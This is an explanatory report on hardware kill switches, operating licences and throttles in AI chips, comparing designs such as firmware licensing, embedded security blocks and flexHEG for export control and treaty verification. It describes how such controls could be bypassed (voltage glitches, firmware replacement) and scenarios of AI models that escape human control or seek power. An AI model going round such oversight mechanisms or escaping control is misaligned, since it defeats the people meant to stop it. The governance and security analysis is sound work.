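# Hardware kill switches in AI chips: what adoption would require

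## What is a hardware kill switch in an AI chip, and who wants one?

A hardware kill switch is a feature of a chip that lets someone other than the chip's operator stop the chip or withhold the permission it needs to run. Most AI chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), and others are accelerators that firms such as Google design for AI work. Data centres run thousands of them together to train AI models and then to answer users. Because advanced AI needs these chips in large numbers and very few companies can make them, researchers have proposed building controls into the chips to enforce export restrictions, halt dangerous AI systems, or let countries check that others are keeping an agreement. No leading chip maker appears to ship a kill switch for any of these purposes.

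A kill switch is one kind of hardware-enabled mechanism, a feature of a chip or its low-level software that reports on or limits the chip's use for governance purposes. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) lists twenty ways of governing AI through hardware and sorts them by whether they monitor, verify or enforce. A kill switch enforces, but much of the public argument about kill switches concerns mechanisms that only monitor or verify.

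### Commands, licences and location checks

On 31 July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned NVIDIA, the leading designer of AI chips, over fears that its H20 chips could be "tracked and turned off remotely" (Fortune, 2025). A chip can have either of these functions without the other. There are also two ways to turn a chip off. If the mechanism fails, one leaves the chip running and the other leaves it off.

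A chip with a remote "off" command runs until someone sends it a message to stop. The sender can do this at any time and for any reason, but an operator can block the message and keep the chip running by cutting its connection to the outside world.

An operating licence is a digitally signed permission for a chip to run until a set date or for a set amount of computing. When the licence runs out, the chip stops or slows down. The licence works as a dead-man's switch because no "off" signal has to reach the chip, so the operator can't avoid the limit by disconnecting it. Somebody can deliver a new licence by hand to a chip with no network connection, and the scheme is usually called "offline licensing".

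The definition at the head of this section covers both remote shutdown and offline licensing, because a chip under offline licensing stops working if its licence is not renewed. Tim Fist, Tao Burga and Vivek Chilukuri distinguish the two in *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. They write that offline licensing "does not imply an at-will remote shutdown capability", and that they do not advocate one. On a narrow reading they are right, since a thirty-day licence cannot be revoked before it expires. But the distinction matters less as licences get shorter, and the holder of a one-hour licence is protected for only an hour. *Keep the Future Human* (2023), a long essay in favour of strict limits on AI, treats this as an advantage, since with short enough increments an authority could turn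 a model off just by withholding the next signal.

Location verification provides evidence of where a chip is, but does not disable it. In its usual form, trusted servers at known places send the chip a short signal (a "ping") and time the reply. A signal cannot travel faster than light, about 300 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply that takes 10 milliseconds has covered at most 3,000 kilometres there and back, and the chip is within 1,500 kilometres of the server. An operator can make the chip look farther away by delaying the reply, but cannot make it look nearer, provided that only the chip can produce the reply. Someone still has to decide how to respond if a chip is in the wrong country, and one option might be to withhold a licence.

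A hardware kill switch is different from software that halts a model or an agent (an AI system that carries out tasks by itself). Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* mostly describes the software kind. OpenAI has a monitoring system that alerts staff to dangerous behaviour, and they must pause the activity unless they can show within thirty minutes that the alarm is false. Salesforce's MuleSoft sells an "Agent Kill Switch" that blocks the credentials an agent needs. A bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), would require companies that sell access to the largest models to be able to stop them, but would put no duty on chip makers. In each case, the company that runs the system stops it, and its chips can still be used for other work.

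NVIDIA's Sentry, announced in September 2026, is the hardest case to classify. It monitors AI agents from a separate processor next to the one they run on. Lacsina, in *Nvidia builds hardware ‘kill switch’ to stop AI agents that go rogue*, reported that it can quarantine an agent within milliseconds, and NVIDIA (2026) describes it as an isolated hardware layer that governs what agents may reach. Sentry therefore uses hardware to stop an agent that crosses a preset boundary, but neither account describes a way for an outsider to control the chip. Despite its headline, Lacsina's article calls Sentry a safety net and says it is not a universal off switch.

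### Keys, firmware and proof

Every serious design for a kill switch relies on digital signatures. The signer keeps a secret number, the private key, and gives out a matching public key. The signer uses the private key to compute a code from a message. Anyone with the public key can check that the code matches that exact message, but only someone with the private key can produce a valid code for a different message. A chip that stores the right public key can therefore tell a genuine licence from a forged one without contacting anybody. Whoever holds the private key is the authoriser, which may be the chip's maker, a regulator or several parties who must sign together.

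Signatures also protect the firmware, the low-level software that starts and manages the chip. If an operator could load its own firmware, it could leave out the licence check. To prevent this, the maker signs the firmware, and a small part of the chip, the root of trust, checks that signature before anything else runs. The root of trust also holds the chip's identity keys. Rollback protection keeps the operator from reinstalling an old version that is genuinely signed but has a known security flaw.

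Remote attestation lets an outside party make this check from a distance. The outside party sends the chip a new random number. The chip combines the number with a fingerprint of its firmware, signs the result with its identity key and sends it back. The outside party then knows which chip answered and what firmware it runs, and the random number prevents anyone from replaying an earlier, genuine answer. Google already checks the chips in its own data centres by similar means, and iPhones use related hardware to block unauthorised applications.

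The best-known proposal, CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) by Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers, combines these parts. Every high-performance data-centre chip would carry a hardened security module, which would block the chip from operating unless its firmware was valid and up to date and, where the rules required an operating licence, that licence was current. The maker or a regulator would renew the licence periodically, much as a software company renews a product key. Aarne, Fist and Withers thought leading firms could build this in eighteen months to four years, and that most of the difficulty lay in protecting it against physical attack.

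### From designer to end user

A kill switch has to be built in near the start of a long supply chain. A company such as NVIDIA, AMD or Google designs the chip. A foundry manufactures it, in most cases the Taiwanese company TSMC, which made over 90 per cent of the world's advanced semiconductors as of 2023, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*. A server maker mounts the chip on boards and in racks, and resellers may sell the servers on. A cloud provider or another data-centre owner runs them, and is the "operator" in the definition above. The end user often rents time on the hardware rather than owning it.

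OpenAI's first chip, Jalapeño, shows how many companies can be involved in a single product. According to OpenAI (2026), OpenAI designed the chip, Broadcom turned the design into silicon and supplied the networking, Celestica contributed the boards and racks, and Microsoft is among the partners whose data centres will house it.

Aarne, Fist and Withers were encouraged that a few allied countries hold the whole supply chain for the most advanced chips, because only those countries would have to agree for every such chip to carry the mechanism. Control is lost further down the chain, among the many resellers and buyers. The CNAS working paper describes a smuggling case in which the buyer set up a shell company in Malaysia, ordered 2,400 AI chips from a reseller, installed them in a local data centre to satisfy inspectors and then shipped them to China. The designer had sold to a reseller, and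 the reseller to an apparently lawful customer. A licence would have given someone further up the chain some control over those chips after the sale.

It would also have given them power over everyone who used the chips. A cloud provider's machines serve many customers, and a switch that disables the whole chip cannot be limited to the customer who is misusing it. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) rejects the full-chip kill switch as too drastic, partly for this reason, and proposes hardware that slows AI work gradually.

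### Four purposes, four key-holders

The oldest and most developed case for a kill switch is enforcing export controls. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, but the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs the controls, has no reliable way to learn who holds a chip once it has left the country. Aarne, Fist and Withers argued in January 2024 that this makes the rules both easy to evade and too broad, because BIS has to restrict smugglers and hospitals alike if it cannot tell them apart. A chip's licence could lapse if its owner turned out to have acquired it illegally or refused a check that the law required. Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, took up the same problem that month, looking for technical features that might qualify a chip for an exemption from the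 controls. According to Ansari's account of their work, NVIDIA's H100 chip already had counters for the operations it performed, and added logic could hold those counts to a maximum set by a licence. Ansari considers this weak protection against a determined cheat, because engineers built the counters for debugging and firmware can access them.

For export controls, the natural authoriser is the maker or BIS, and the opponent has physical possession of the chip and may have state backing. The CNAS proposal concedes that commercial security features are not designed to withstand such an opponent. The defence may not need to be perfect, though, because a smuggler wants thousands of working chips. Making each one slow and expensive to unlock, or likely to break in the attempt, is enough to disrupt much of the trade.

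Richard Ho, OpenAI's head of hardware, argued for kill switches with a different purpose, stopping an AI system that has escaped human control, at the AI Infra Summit in Santa Clara in September 2025. He said that safety work today is mostly software and "assumes that you can pull the plug on the hardware." He called the models "devious" and wanted the safeguards built into the hardware. According to The Next Platform's *OpenAI Lays Out The Principles Of Global-Scale Computing*, the real-time kill switches would go into the orchestration fabric, the layer that connects the machines in a cluster and assigns their work. The chips themselves would get sensors for abnormal patterns of computing and memory use, and protected areas for enforcing safety policies. Ho's switch falls outside the strict definition because it would be part of the cluster and presumably controlled by the operator, though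 people often cite him as wanting kill switches in chips.

The opponent in Ho's scenario is an AI model that cannot open a chip's casing without human help, but may have taken over every computer its operator uses to give orders. The switch must therefore be out of reach of any software the model can access. It must also work in seconds, so a thirty-day licence would be useless.

A kill switch would be more useful in a slower emergency. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) describes a scenario in which a laboratory discovers that a common way of developing AI yields power-seeking systems able to make bioweapons. Every developer would then have to stop, and a switch controlled by the operator can't force an unwilling developer to do so. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes offline licensing as a "pause button" for such a case, with governments or an international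 body approving or refusing each renewal. The danger is similar to Ho's, but a public authority would control the switch instead of the operator, and those trying to defeat it could include companies with their own engineers.

Enforcing a treaty is the most demanding use of the hardware. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024), a memo by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, proposes using it this way. They argue that no government will hold back its own AI programme unless it is confident that its rivals have no technical means of breaking the rules, and that punishing a breach afterwards is of little use if the breach is a catastrophe. A secure processor beside each AI chip would check every large computation against rules set by a multilateral process, such as a cap on the size of training runs or a requirement to hold an unexpired licence.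 Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Part III* of a series on such chips, also find that the chips' most distinctive advantages are in international governance. Aarne had co-written the CNAS report the year before, so the same person can want the mechanism for quite different purposes.

The keys cannot then belong to one country, so the parties would have to sign licences jointly. If BIS alone signed them, China's AI industry would depend on the US Commerce Department's approval, and China would have every reason to refuse. The check would also have to withstand a state with its own chip laboratories, physical possession of the hardware and years to work on it. Bengio and colleagues therefore ask that there be no technically viable way to bypass the check, even with highly sophisticated tampering, without permanently ruining the chip. One of their suggestions is a small incendiary charge. They hoped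 for compelling prototypes by the end of 2025, but in April 2026 Ansari still classed on-chip metering of computation, which such limits depend on, as lacking a working prototype.

Ansari also disputes the standard that a treaty chip must be tamper-proof, meaning that interference fails. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency rely on seals that show when somebody has broken them, not on equipment that nobody can break. By that analogy, a treaty chip need only be tamper-evident, meaning that interference leaves a trace that can be found. This is easier to achieve, but somebody has to inspect the chips. In the memo, Bengio and colleagues counted it as an advantage of their design that it might not need human inspections.

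The remaining purpose, deterring theft, has the fewest advocates, and the argument for it relies on a comparison with phones. The CNAS working paper notes that the security module in Apple's devices helps deter thieves, and by extension a GPU that will not run once stolen is hardly worth stealing. Here the authoriser is the rightful owner, the operator is the thief, and the protection only has to cost more to defeat than the chip would sell for. This purpose is much the easiest to accept, but it is a poor guide to the others. As NVIDIA has pointed out, "find my phone" is optional and controlled by the user, while a switch controlled by a government would be neither.

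### What chips can already do

In NVIDIA's post *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, chief security officer David Reber Jr. wrote that "NVIDIA GPUs do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors." His main objection is that a kill switch would create a single point of failure that attackers could exploit. MLex covered the post in *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025) on 6 August 2025, within a week of China summoning the company.

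The denial is consistent with what outsiders have found in the chips: most of the parts of a licensing system, but no licence requirement. According to the CNAS working paper, NVIDIA's recent data-centre GPUs check their firmware, block rollback and can isolate data while processing it. They also support remote attestation, which might be used to check location, and have the counters that interested RAND. Some chip firms go further and sell operating licences that let them remotely deactivate particular features of a chip, though that is still some way from disabling a whole chip for reasons of state. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* presents its authors' earlier design for a firmware-only off-switch, which uses security hardware that chips already have, as the quickest route to deployment, but concedes that a sophisticated physical attack could defeat it.

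Ho's employer, OpenAI, has not yet publicly followed his advice. When it unveiled Jalapeño in June 2026, with Ho leading its hardware programme, it wrote about speed, cost and energy use but did not mention a kill switch.

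## How would a chip stop working without permission?

To enforce an operating licence, a chip needs a way to check the licence, a meter that counts down whatever the licence allows, and a mechanism that stops or slows the chip when the count runs out. Kulp and colleagues at RAND divided the problem this way in January 2024, and *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) uses the same division. Checking the licence is the easiest part, because digital signatures already do it well. But an operator who cannot forge a licence may still be able to interfere with the meter or the stopping mechanism.

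Four published designs aim to stop a chip from working without permission, each through a different part of the hardware. One uses the chip's existing firmware, one builds thousands of small locks into the chip, one seals a second processor in with the chip, and one slows down the chip's memory. James Petrie wrote or co-wrote the first three, so the designs are less independent than they might look.

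### Licensing in firmware

In *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design*, Petrie (2024) looked for the simplest scheme that could run on chips customers already own. The licence is a small file, signed by the regulator, with three entries: the number of clock cycles (ticks of the chip's internal clock) it allows, the identity number of the chip it is for, and the licence's serial number. Petrie's example licence allows 10^15 cycles, which would last about eight days on an NVIDIA A100 running at 1.41 billion cycles per second.

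When the chip starts, its root of trust first checks that the firmware is genuine. The firmware then searches the chip's memory for a licence and makes four checks:

- The chip number in the licence matches this chip.
- The serial number is higher than that of any licence the chip has already used.
- The allowance is a sensible number (a negative one would fail, for example).
- The signature matches the regulator's public key, which is part of the firmware.

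If no licence passes, the chip reports an error and does no computing. If one passes, the firmware records its serial number, adds the licensed cycles to the chip's allowance and lets the chip start work. Each cycle the chip runs reduces the allowance by one. When the allowance reaches zero, the chip halts and the firmware searches for another licence. Owners could load several licences in advance to avoid interruptions. They could also hoard licences in case the regulator stops issuing them, so Petrie suggests that regulators require proof, by remote attestation, that a chip has used its old licences before it can receive new ones.

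The serial number stops an owner from reusing a licence only if the owner cannot erase the chip's record of past licences. Petrie would keep that record in spare fuses, which are tiny switches that the chip can set but nobody can reset. A chip may have only tens or hundreds to spare. With 100 fuses and one fuse per licence, each licence would have to last about 18 days to cover a five-year life. The regulator could then take more than two weeks to stop a chip, which might be acceptable for catching smugglers but is far too slow for an emergency. Petrie's alternative is for the chip to generate random data at each start and wait for the regulator to sign it. This needs no record of past licences, but the chip can't start without an answer from the regulator.

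The H100's rollback protection needs memory that the owner cannot rewrite, so Petrie infers that the chip already has the essential hardware. It is not publicly known how much of that memory is free.

Clock cycles are a crude measure of use because the clock ticks whether the chip is training a model or simulating the weather. The RAND researchers listed more selective measures, including arithmetic operations, transfers to memory, energy and the data that chips send each other. A cap on data between chips, for instance, would mainly restrict jobs that run on many chips at once. Petrie chose clock cycles because every AI chip can count them and he wanted only to turn chips on or off. Chips probably also have several clocks, which firmware could compare to detect tampering.

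According to Ansari, RAND's version of offline licensing would cut an unlicensed chip to 1 per cent of its performance instead of halting it, and the RAND researchers noted a similarity to Intel On Demand, a product that unlocks processor features for a fee. An operator would need a hundred unlicensed chips to match the output of one licensed chip, so the slowdown is close enough to a shutdown for most purposes. A chip that still runs slowly is presumably also easier to restore if a renewal arrives late.

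Petrie's paper gives the least detail on how the chip would halt. Petrie acknowledges that an attacker might disable the halting mechanism or find a way to use the chip that avoids the checks, and says the defences depend on how the maker implements them. An outsider cannot be more specific because makers do not publish enough about their chips, so the paper leaves this decisive step undesigned.

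Another problem is getting the firmware onto chips already in use. A firmware update could add licensing without new hardware, but the chips' owners would have to install it, and most would have no reason to. Petrie suggests that governments compel the update or make it a condition of easier export approval in future, or that makers tie it to the warranty. The owner would then prove by remote attestation that the chip can no longer run the old firmware. Law-abiding companies would probably comply, but a smuggler has no warranty or export approval to lose and could leave the old firmware in place. For export control, the scheme would therefore work best on chips that leave the factory with licensing installed.

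### Thousands of locks in one chip

Firmware licensing depends on a signature check that runs at a predictable moment when the chip starts. In the usual physical attack, the attacker replaces the firmware and disturbs the chip's voltage at exactly that moment, which can make an unprotected chip accept the false signature (Petrie and Aarne, *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, 2025).

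In *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, Petrie proposes replacing the single check with thousands, using small "security blocks" spread through the chip. Each block would have its own random-number generator, signature checker and counter, and would also do a small job that the chip needs in order to work.

When the chip powers on, every block has an allowance of zero. Each block generates a random 128-bit number, and a controller on the chip collects these numbers and sends them to the authoriser, probably through the chip's owner. The authoriser signs a separate licence for each number. The controller returns each licence to its block, which checks the signature against a public key fixed in its wiring and raises its allowance. The block then subtracts one for every operation and stops working when the allowance reaches zero. The controller does not have to be trustworthy, because a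 forged or misdirected licence would fail the block's check.

This design also specifies how the chip would stop working, which the firmware design leaves open. A block might add numbers, or it might route data by sending a packet left if its address begins with 0 and right if it begins with 1. If the blocks stop, the chip can't complete additions or deliver data, so its results are useless. Because there is no separate stopping mechanism to disconnect, an attacker would have to defeat most of the blocks without damaging the adjacent working circuits, and repeat the work on each chip.

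The obvious worry is that thousands of extra circuits would take up too much of an expensive chip. Most of each block is the signature checker. A compact circuit for ECDSA, a widely used signature algorithm, takes about 9,000 logic gates, or 36,000 transistors at four to a gate. The random-number generator can be as small as 70 transistors. Petrie rounds the total up to 40,000 per block, and an H100 has 80 billion transistors, so for 10,000 blocks:

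10,000 × 40,000 = 400 million transistors

400 million ÷ 80 billion = 0.005, or 0.5 per cent of the chip

This figure is a share of the transistors, and it equals the share of the area only if the blocks are packed as densely as the rest of the chip. Ansari considers 40,000 transistors a tight budget, because in smart cards and payment terminals the defences against voltage glitches and against spying on power use take up a lot of space. But even blocks five times as large would occupy only 2.5 per cent of the chip, and a design with only 1,000 of these larger blocks would need 0.25 per cent, so area is unlikely to rule the idea out. Petrie himself points out that the blocks would also complicate the chip's layout, and that a faulty block could stop legitimate work.

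The random numbers prevent an owner from saving old licences and using them again. An old licence would work only if a block happened to generate a number that the authoriser had already signed. Petrie estimates the odds by counting all the licences that might exist after five years. He assumes 1,000 blocks per chip, a million chips and two licences per block per day:

1,000 × 1,000,000 × 2 × 5 × 365 = 3.65 × 10^12

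The paper gives 36 × 10^12, which is ten times too high and would be correct for 10,000 blocks per chip. The error doesn't change the conclusion. A 128-bit number has about 3.4 × 10^38 possible values, so the chance that a new one matches an old licence is about 1 in 10^26, or roughly 1 in 10^25 using the printed figure. An attacker who could try a million new numbers every second would take about three trillion years to find a match.

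The paper does not calculate how many licences the authoriser would have to sign under the same assumptions. A million chips with 1,000 blocks each would need two billion licences a day, or about 23,000 every second. O'Gara and colleagues list managing licences across hundreds of thousands of chips among the unsolved questions.

Restarts could be a bigger nuisance for operators. Under both of Petrie's designs, a chip loses its remaining allowance when it powers off. With firmware licensing, the owner can keep spare licences on the chip and start again at once. With security blocks, nobody can prepare a licence in advance, because the blocks generate new random numbers after every start. Petrie suggests making licences last for days so that chips can keep working through a network failure, but a chip that restarted during the failure would not work until somebody got its new numbers to the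 authoriser another way.

Petrie would also mix different kinds of block on the same chip, so that one flaw would not unlock all of them. One variant replaces the random number with a counter made of one-way fuses, and 2,000 fuses would be enough for daily licences over five years. Another uses secret keys shared with the authoriser, in case quantum computers break public-key signatures.

The most unusual variant uses no cryptography. The block and the authoriser share 10,000 secret bits, and each licence must reveal 50 that the block picks at random. After 100 licences, an eavesdropper might know half the secret and have to guess about 25 of the next 50 bits. Trying all 2^25 (about 34 million) combinations would take about a year at one per second. Both secret-based variants have the drawback of storing a secret worth stealing on the chip, whereas the main design stores only a public key.

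### A second processor in a sealed box

Security blocks can check whether a chip has permission to run, but not what it is running. A flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, would let permission depend on the work itself. David Dalrymple came up with the original concept, and Bengio and colleagues proposed it for enforcing treaties. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), which Dalrymple co-authored, expands on the concept. Its design would put a "guarantee processor" between the AI chip and the rest of the data centre, and seal both the processor and the chip in an enclosure that detects tampering.

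The guarantee processor can read the data and instructions going in and out of the AI chip and check them against a set of rules. A rule might let small jobs run freely but require a current licence for any job above a certain amount of computing. Guarantee processors on different chips can exchange signed messages to add up the computing in a training run spread over thousands of chips. A security block could not do this because it counts only its own operations.

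Operating licences are optional in this design, but the update rule could work as a dead-man's switch without them. Petrie and colleagues suggest requiring each guarantee processor to install a firmware update about every three months, and to block the AI chip if it does not get one. They present this as a way to keep security and rules up to date. But if the parties who approve updates stopped approving them, every chip under the rule would presumably stop working within about three months, regardless of its use.

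The chip can also stop working if someone breaks into its enclosure. If the enclosure's sensors detect an intrusion, they trigger a circuit that erases the secret keys and can also blow many microscopic fuses on the AI chip, ruining it permanently. The designers keep this circuit separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody can set it off remotely.

To block a chip, the guarantee processor has to control something the chip needs. Petrie and Aarne propose an "interlock", in which all data entering or leaving the chip passes through a buffer that the guarantee processor controls. They think the most promising place for it is the network interface controller, which connects a chip to the data-centre network. Recent controllers already contain programmable processors and encryption hardware, and Amazon installs its own in NVIDIA-based servers, so another company might be able to build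 the interlock without the chip maker's help. This version would be weaker than a full interlock because the controller handles traffic between servers, while chips inside one server can also communicate directly. It would therefore do more to stop a large training run than to stop a single machine.

The guarantee processor could also be built into the AI chip itself, where it would have the best access to data and be hardest to remove, but this would work only for new chips. A retrofitted card could read an existing chip's memory through a spare slot, though an attacker could detach or deceive it more easily. Software is the quickest to deploy. Modern chips have isolated processing areas that let a developer prove which program it ran, but nothing forces the developer to run the same program next time. Software can therefore supply evidence for deciding whether to renew a licence, but another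 mechanism has to enforce the decision.

How much computing power the guarantee processor needs depends on the rules. Petrie and Aarne would like it to be able to repeat the work of one of the 192 processing units in an NVIDIA Blackwell chip as a spot check, which would take about 0.5 per cent of the Blackwell's computing power. Ansari warns that the AI chip may run more slowly if everything it sends and receives has to pass through another processor. Nobody has published a figure for how much slower it would be.

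The enclosure has the longest commercial history of any part of the design. Manufacturers have used sealed, tamper-detecting enclosures for decades to protect the processors that handle cryptographic keys. As of April 2025, four such products from IBM and Private Machines held the highest rating under the US standard, and Petrie and Aarne knew of none that had been publicly broken. However, an AI chip gives off a lot of heat, and the enclosure would have to release it while still keeping out an attacker's tools.

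### Slowing the chip by degrees

An authoriser might want to slow a chip without stopping it, for instance if it only suspects that an AI system is misbehaving. In *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, engineers at Princeton University present a design that does this by restricting the chip's memory system and leaving its arithmetic circuits alone. They reason that a chip cannot compute faster than its data arrives, and that memory controls need only small additions to circuits that designers already know well.

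A language model answers a user in two phases that use memory differently. In prefill, it processes the whole prompt at once, computing heavily and reusing much of the same data. In decode, it produces the answer one piece at a time, and the chip spends much of its time waiting for memory. As a result, two of the team's controls have almost opposite effects in the two phases. The table shows how much speed is lost when each control cuts its resource to an eighth or makes the delay eight times as long. The L2 cache stores recently used data for the whole chip, while "shared memory", despite its name, is a smaller store inside each core.

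| Control | Speed lost in prefill | Speed lost in decode |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller L2 cache | 80% | 3% |
| Longer delay in reaching the L2 cache | 3% | 80% |
| Fewer replies per second from the L2 cache | 66% | 19% |
| Fewer simultaneous accesses to shared memory | 63% | 17% |

An authoriser would have to combine at least two of these controls to slow a whole chatbot service. In most pairs, the second control adds little because the first has already created a bottleneck. A few pairs slow the chip more than their separate effects would suggest. For example, a smaller cache makes the chip fetch more data from its main memory during prefill, so slowing the main memory as well has a larger effect than it would with a full-sized cache.

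None of the controls needs much hardware. The cache-size control takes 5,120 flip-flops (circuits that store one bit each), the delay and reply-rate controls take between 10,000 and 11,000 each, and the shared-memory control needs none. The chip also slows down quickly. With the shared-memory control, it settles at its new speed within about 5,000 clock cycles, or 3.5 microseconds. Shrinking the cache takes up to 80,000 cycles, because old data stays in the closed-off part until new data replaces it. The paper lists this as about 50 milliseconds, but 80,000 cycles take 57 microseconds at its stated clock speed of 1,410 MHz.

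The team also ran six programs unrelated to language models, including scientific and graphics software. The three cache controls slowed these programs far less than they slowed the AI work. So did the shared-memory control, except on a physics-style simulation that also depends on shared memory. Switching off some of the chip's cores slowed nearly everything. The cache and shared-memory controls therefore have an advantage on a machine that several customers share, because they slow most other software much less. They would still slow a harmless language model as much as a dangerous one.

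All these results come from a simulation of an A100, a chip two generations older than Blackwell. The team expects the same pattern in newer chips because they have the same kinds of memory, but the exact losses could differ.

The throttle is a mild penalty for running without a licence. At the deepest cut tested, the AI work still runs at about a fifth of its normal speed, so an operator could make up the loss with five times as many chips. Under RAND's scheme, it would take a hundred times as many. The throttle is better suited to slowing a suspect AI system while people investigate.

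The throttle also needs a trigger, which the team leaves to others to design. An operator could block a signed message from outside, as with any remote "off" command. Connecting the throttle to an operating licence would avoid this problem.

### How the designs compare

| Design | New silicon | Use on chips already sold | Physical strength | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firmware licensing | None | Yes, if the maker signs an update and the owner installs it | Weak; one well-timed glitch may defeat it | Design only, using features already on sale |
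| Embedded off-switches | About 0.5% of an H100's transistors for 10,000 blocks | No | Potentially strong; an attacker must defeat most of the blocks | Design only |
| Guarantee processor (flexHEG) | An extra processor and an enclosure, or a modified network controller | Possibly, by retrofit | Depends on the enclosure | A prototype that measures power use |
| Memory throttle | Under 11,000 flip-flops per control | No | Untested; the design assumes nobody can alter the chip | Simulation |

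Designs that can be added to existing chips are easier to attack, while the most deeply embedded designs require a new generation of chips. Petrie proposes starting with firmware and moving to stronger hardware later, keeping the same licences and approval process. This seems sensible, as the regulator would gain practice issuing licences before much depended on them.

In April 2026, Ansari rated mechanisms like these on a four-point scale. "Currently deployable" means a production system or working prototype exists. "Near-term" means the mechanism needs engineering but no fundamental research. "Requires R&D" means it is plausible but has no working prototype, and "speculative" means there is no clear way to build it. Ansari based the ratings on a review of published work and took the more cautious view where sources disagreed.

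Licensing that builds on the security features of today's chips is near-term on this scale, but it is rated "requires R&D" if it has to withstand a government with physical access to the chips. Embedded off-switches, flexHEG and on-chip metering of computation also require R&D. So does remote disablement, which Ansari also calls politically speculative because of objections over sovereignty. Systems in which several parties must jointly approve a training run are speculative. The Princeton throttle appeared three months later and has no rating.

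Ansari favours adapting the performance counters in existing chips for domestic rules, where cloud providers are likely to cooperate, and using guarantee processors in sealed enclosures for international agreements. Petrie's security blocks have drawn the objection that they lie exposed across the chip with no single protective boundary. This seems less serious than it sounds, because the blocks are meant to keep working as a system if some are lost, while a guarantee processor is a single point of failure. The two approaches could also be combined, and Petrie's paper lists secure enclosures among the extra protections for his blocks.

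None of these papers reports an AI chip that has accepted a licence, used it up and then stopped. The flexHEG prototype that Petrie and Aarne mention takes detailed power measurements from outside the chip, so it tests the monitoring but not the mechanism that would stop the chip. Firmware licensing would be the easiest design to try, and Petrie guessed in 2024 that a proof of concept would take three months. However, trying it on a current NVIDIA chip would require firmware signed by NVIDIA.

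## Can the switch be made secure against both removal and abuse?

A kill switch can fail in two ways. The chip's owner may disable it and keep computing without permission, or an outside attacker, an insider at the authoriser, or a government may use it to stop chips whose owners have done nothing wrong. Measures against one failure can worsen the other. For example, making the switch hard to alter or bypass helps prevent removal, but makes it just as hard for a lawful owner to escape a switch that someone is abusing.

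### Who would try to remove it

Ansari sorts the likely attackers into three tiers, the weakest being companies that want to avoid the cost of licences or reporting. They would mostly look for flaws in software, and Ansari thinks signed firmware and similar protections, which the H100 already has in some form, can in principle stop them. Petrie and Aarne also expect the risk of whistleblowers to limit a company's attempt to a few trusted employees, though they cite Volkswagen, where dozens of people helped cheat on emissions tests.

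The middle tier consists of well-funded private groups working where the authorities leave them alone. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* focuses mainly on a secret billion-dollar project, and aims to prevent it from unlocking 10,000 or more chips. Such a project could spend up to $100,000 on each of 10,000 chips, so adding a few thousand dollars to the cost of unlocking each one would not be enough. These groups can attack chips physically, but Ansari expects them to do so selectively.

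States have laboratories that can examine and alter individual chips, but Ansari thinks even a state could not plausibly do this to thousands of chips one at a time. Ansari worries more that a state might plant a flaw during design or manufacture, affecting a whole production run. Petrie and Aarne are less reassured, because a state that broke a treaty openly could assign thousands of experts to defeating the switch and make any successful method routine. If the experts found a flaw in the switch's logic, they might be able to exploit it on every chip the state owned, however well the chips were sealed.

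O'Gara and colleagues call a measure tamper-proof if it puts tampering beyond the ability and budget of every relevant attacker. By that definition, a chip could be tamper-proof against a company but not against a state. Protection against states does not seem to exist yet for AI chips. *AI Security Priorities*, a research agenda from July 2026, still lists the technical specifications for it as future work, with a tamper-resistant GPU module as the end goal. The flexHEG designers have also lowered their aims. Dalrymple originally proposed a device with no software bugs that nobody could tamper with, but Petrie and colleagues concluded that key parts of this were probably infeasible, at least for early versions.

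### When evidence of tampering is enough

Ansari instead proposes making tampering cost more than compliance for companies and private groups, and ensuring that a state that tampers leaves traces. Tamper-evident enclosures are easier to build, partly because they probably need no battery or self-destruct mechanism. Petrie and Aarne think a team could adapt existing seals, locks and cameras to AI chips within one to three years.

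Inspectors would not have to examine every chip. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, work out the odds for testing newly made chips, and the same arithmetic applies to chips in a data centre. If inspectors examine a random share *p* of the chips, and someone has altered *n* of them, the chance of examining at least one altered chip is:

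1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If inspectors examine one chip in a thousand, their chance of finding at least one altered chip is about 10 per cent when 100 have been altered, 63 per cent when 1,000 have, and 99 per cent when 5,000 have. This assumes that inspectors recognise every altered chip they examine, which may be optimistic, since attackers could apparently defeat some Cold War seals. Even if inspectors recognised only half of the altered chips they examined, they would have a 92 per cent chance of catching someone who had altered 5,000. Sampling therefore works well against anyone who needs thousands of chips, but is unlikely to catch someone who needs only a few.

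The method also depends on inspectors being able to find the chips. Aarne and Petrie propose a register of who owns each chip, but an owner could still report some as lost in order to alter them in private. Operating licences would help, because the authoriser could refuse to renew the licence of any missing chip. Evidence of tampering is of little use for smuggled chips, because no inspector will see it, and this is a problem for export control.

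Evidence of tampering also deters only attackers who want to avoid being caught. CNAS distinguishes minimally, covertly and openly adversarial settings. Attackers in the first two want to avoid discovery, so the risk of leaving a broken seal can deter them. In an openly adversarial setting, such as a state abandoning a treaty, the violation is already known and a broken seal adds little. Petrie and Aarne would therefore use tamper-evident enclosures to verify what a chip has done. Where the owner has promised not to do something in future, they would want an enclosure that permanently disables the chip if someone tampers with it.

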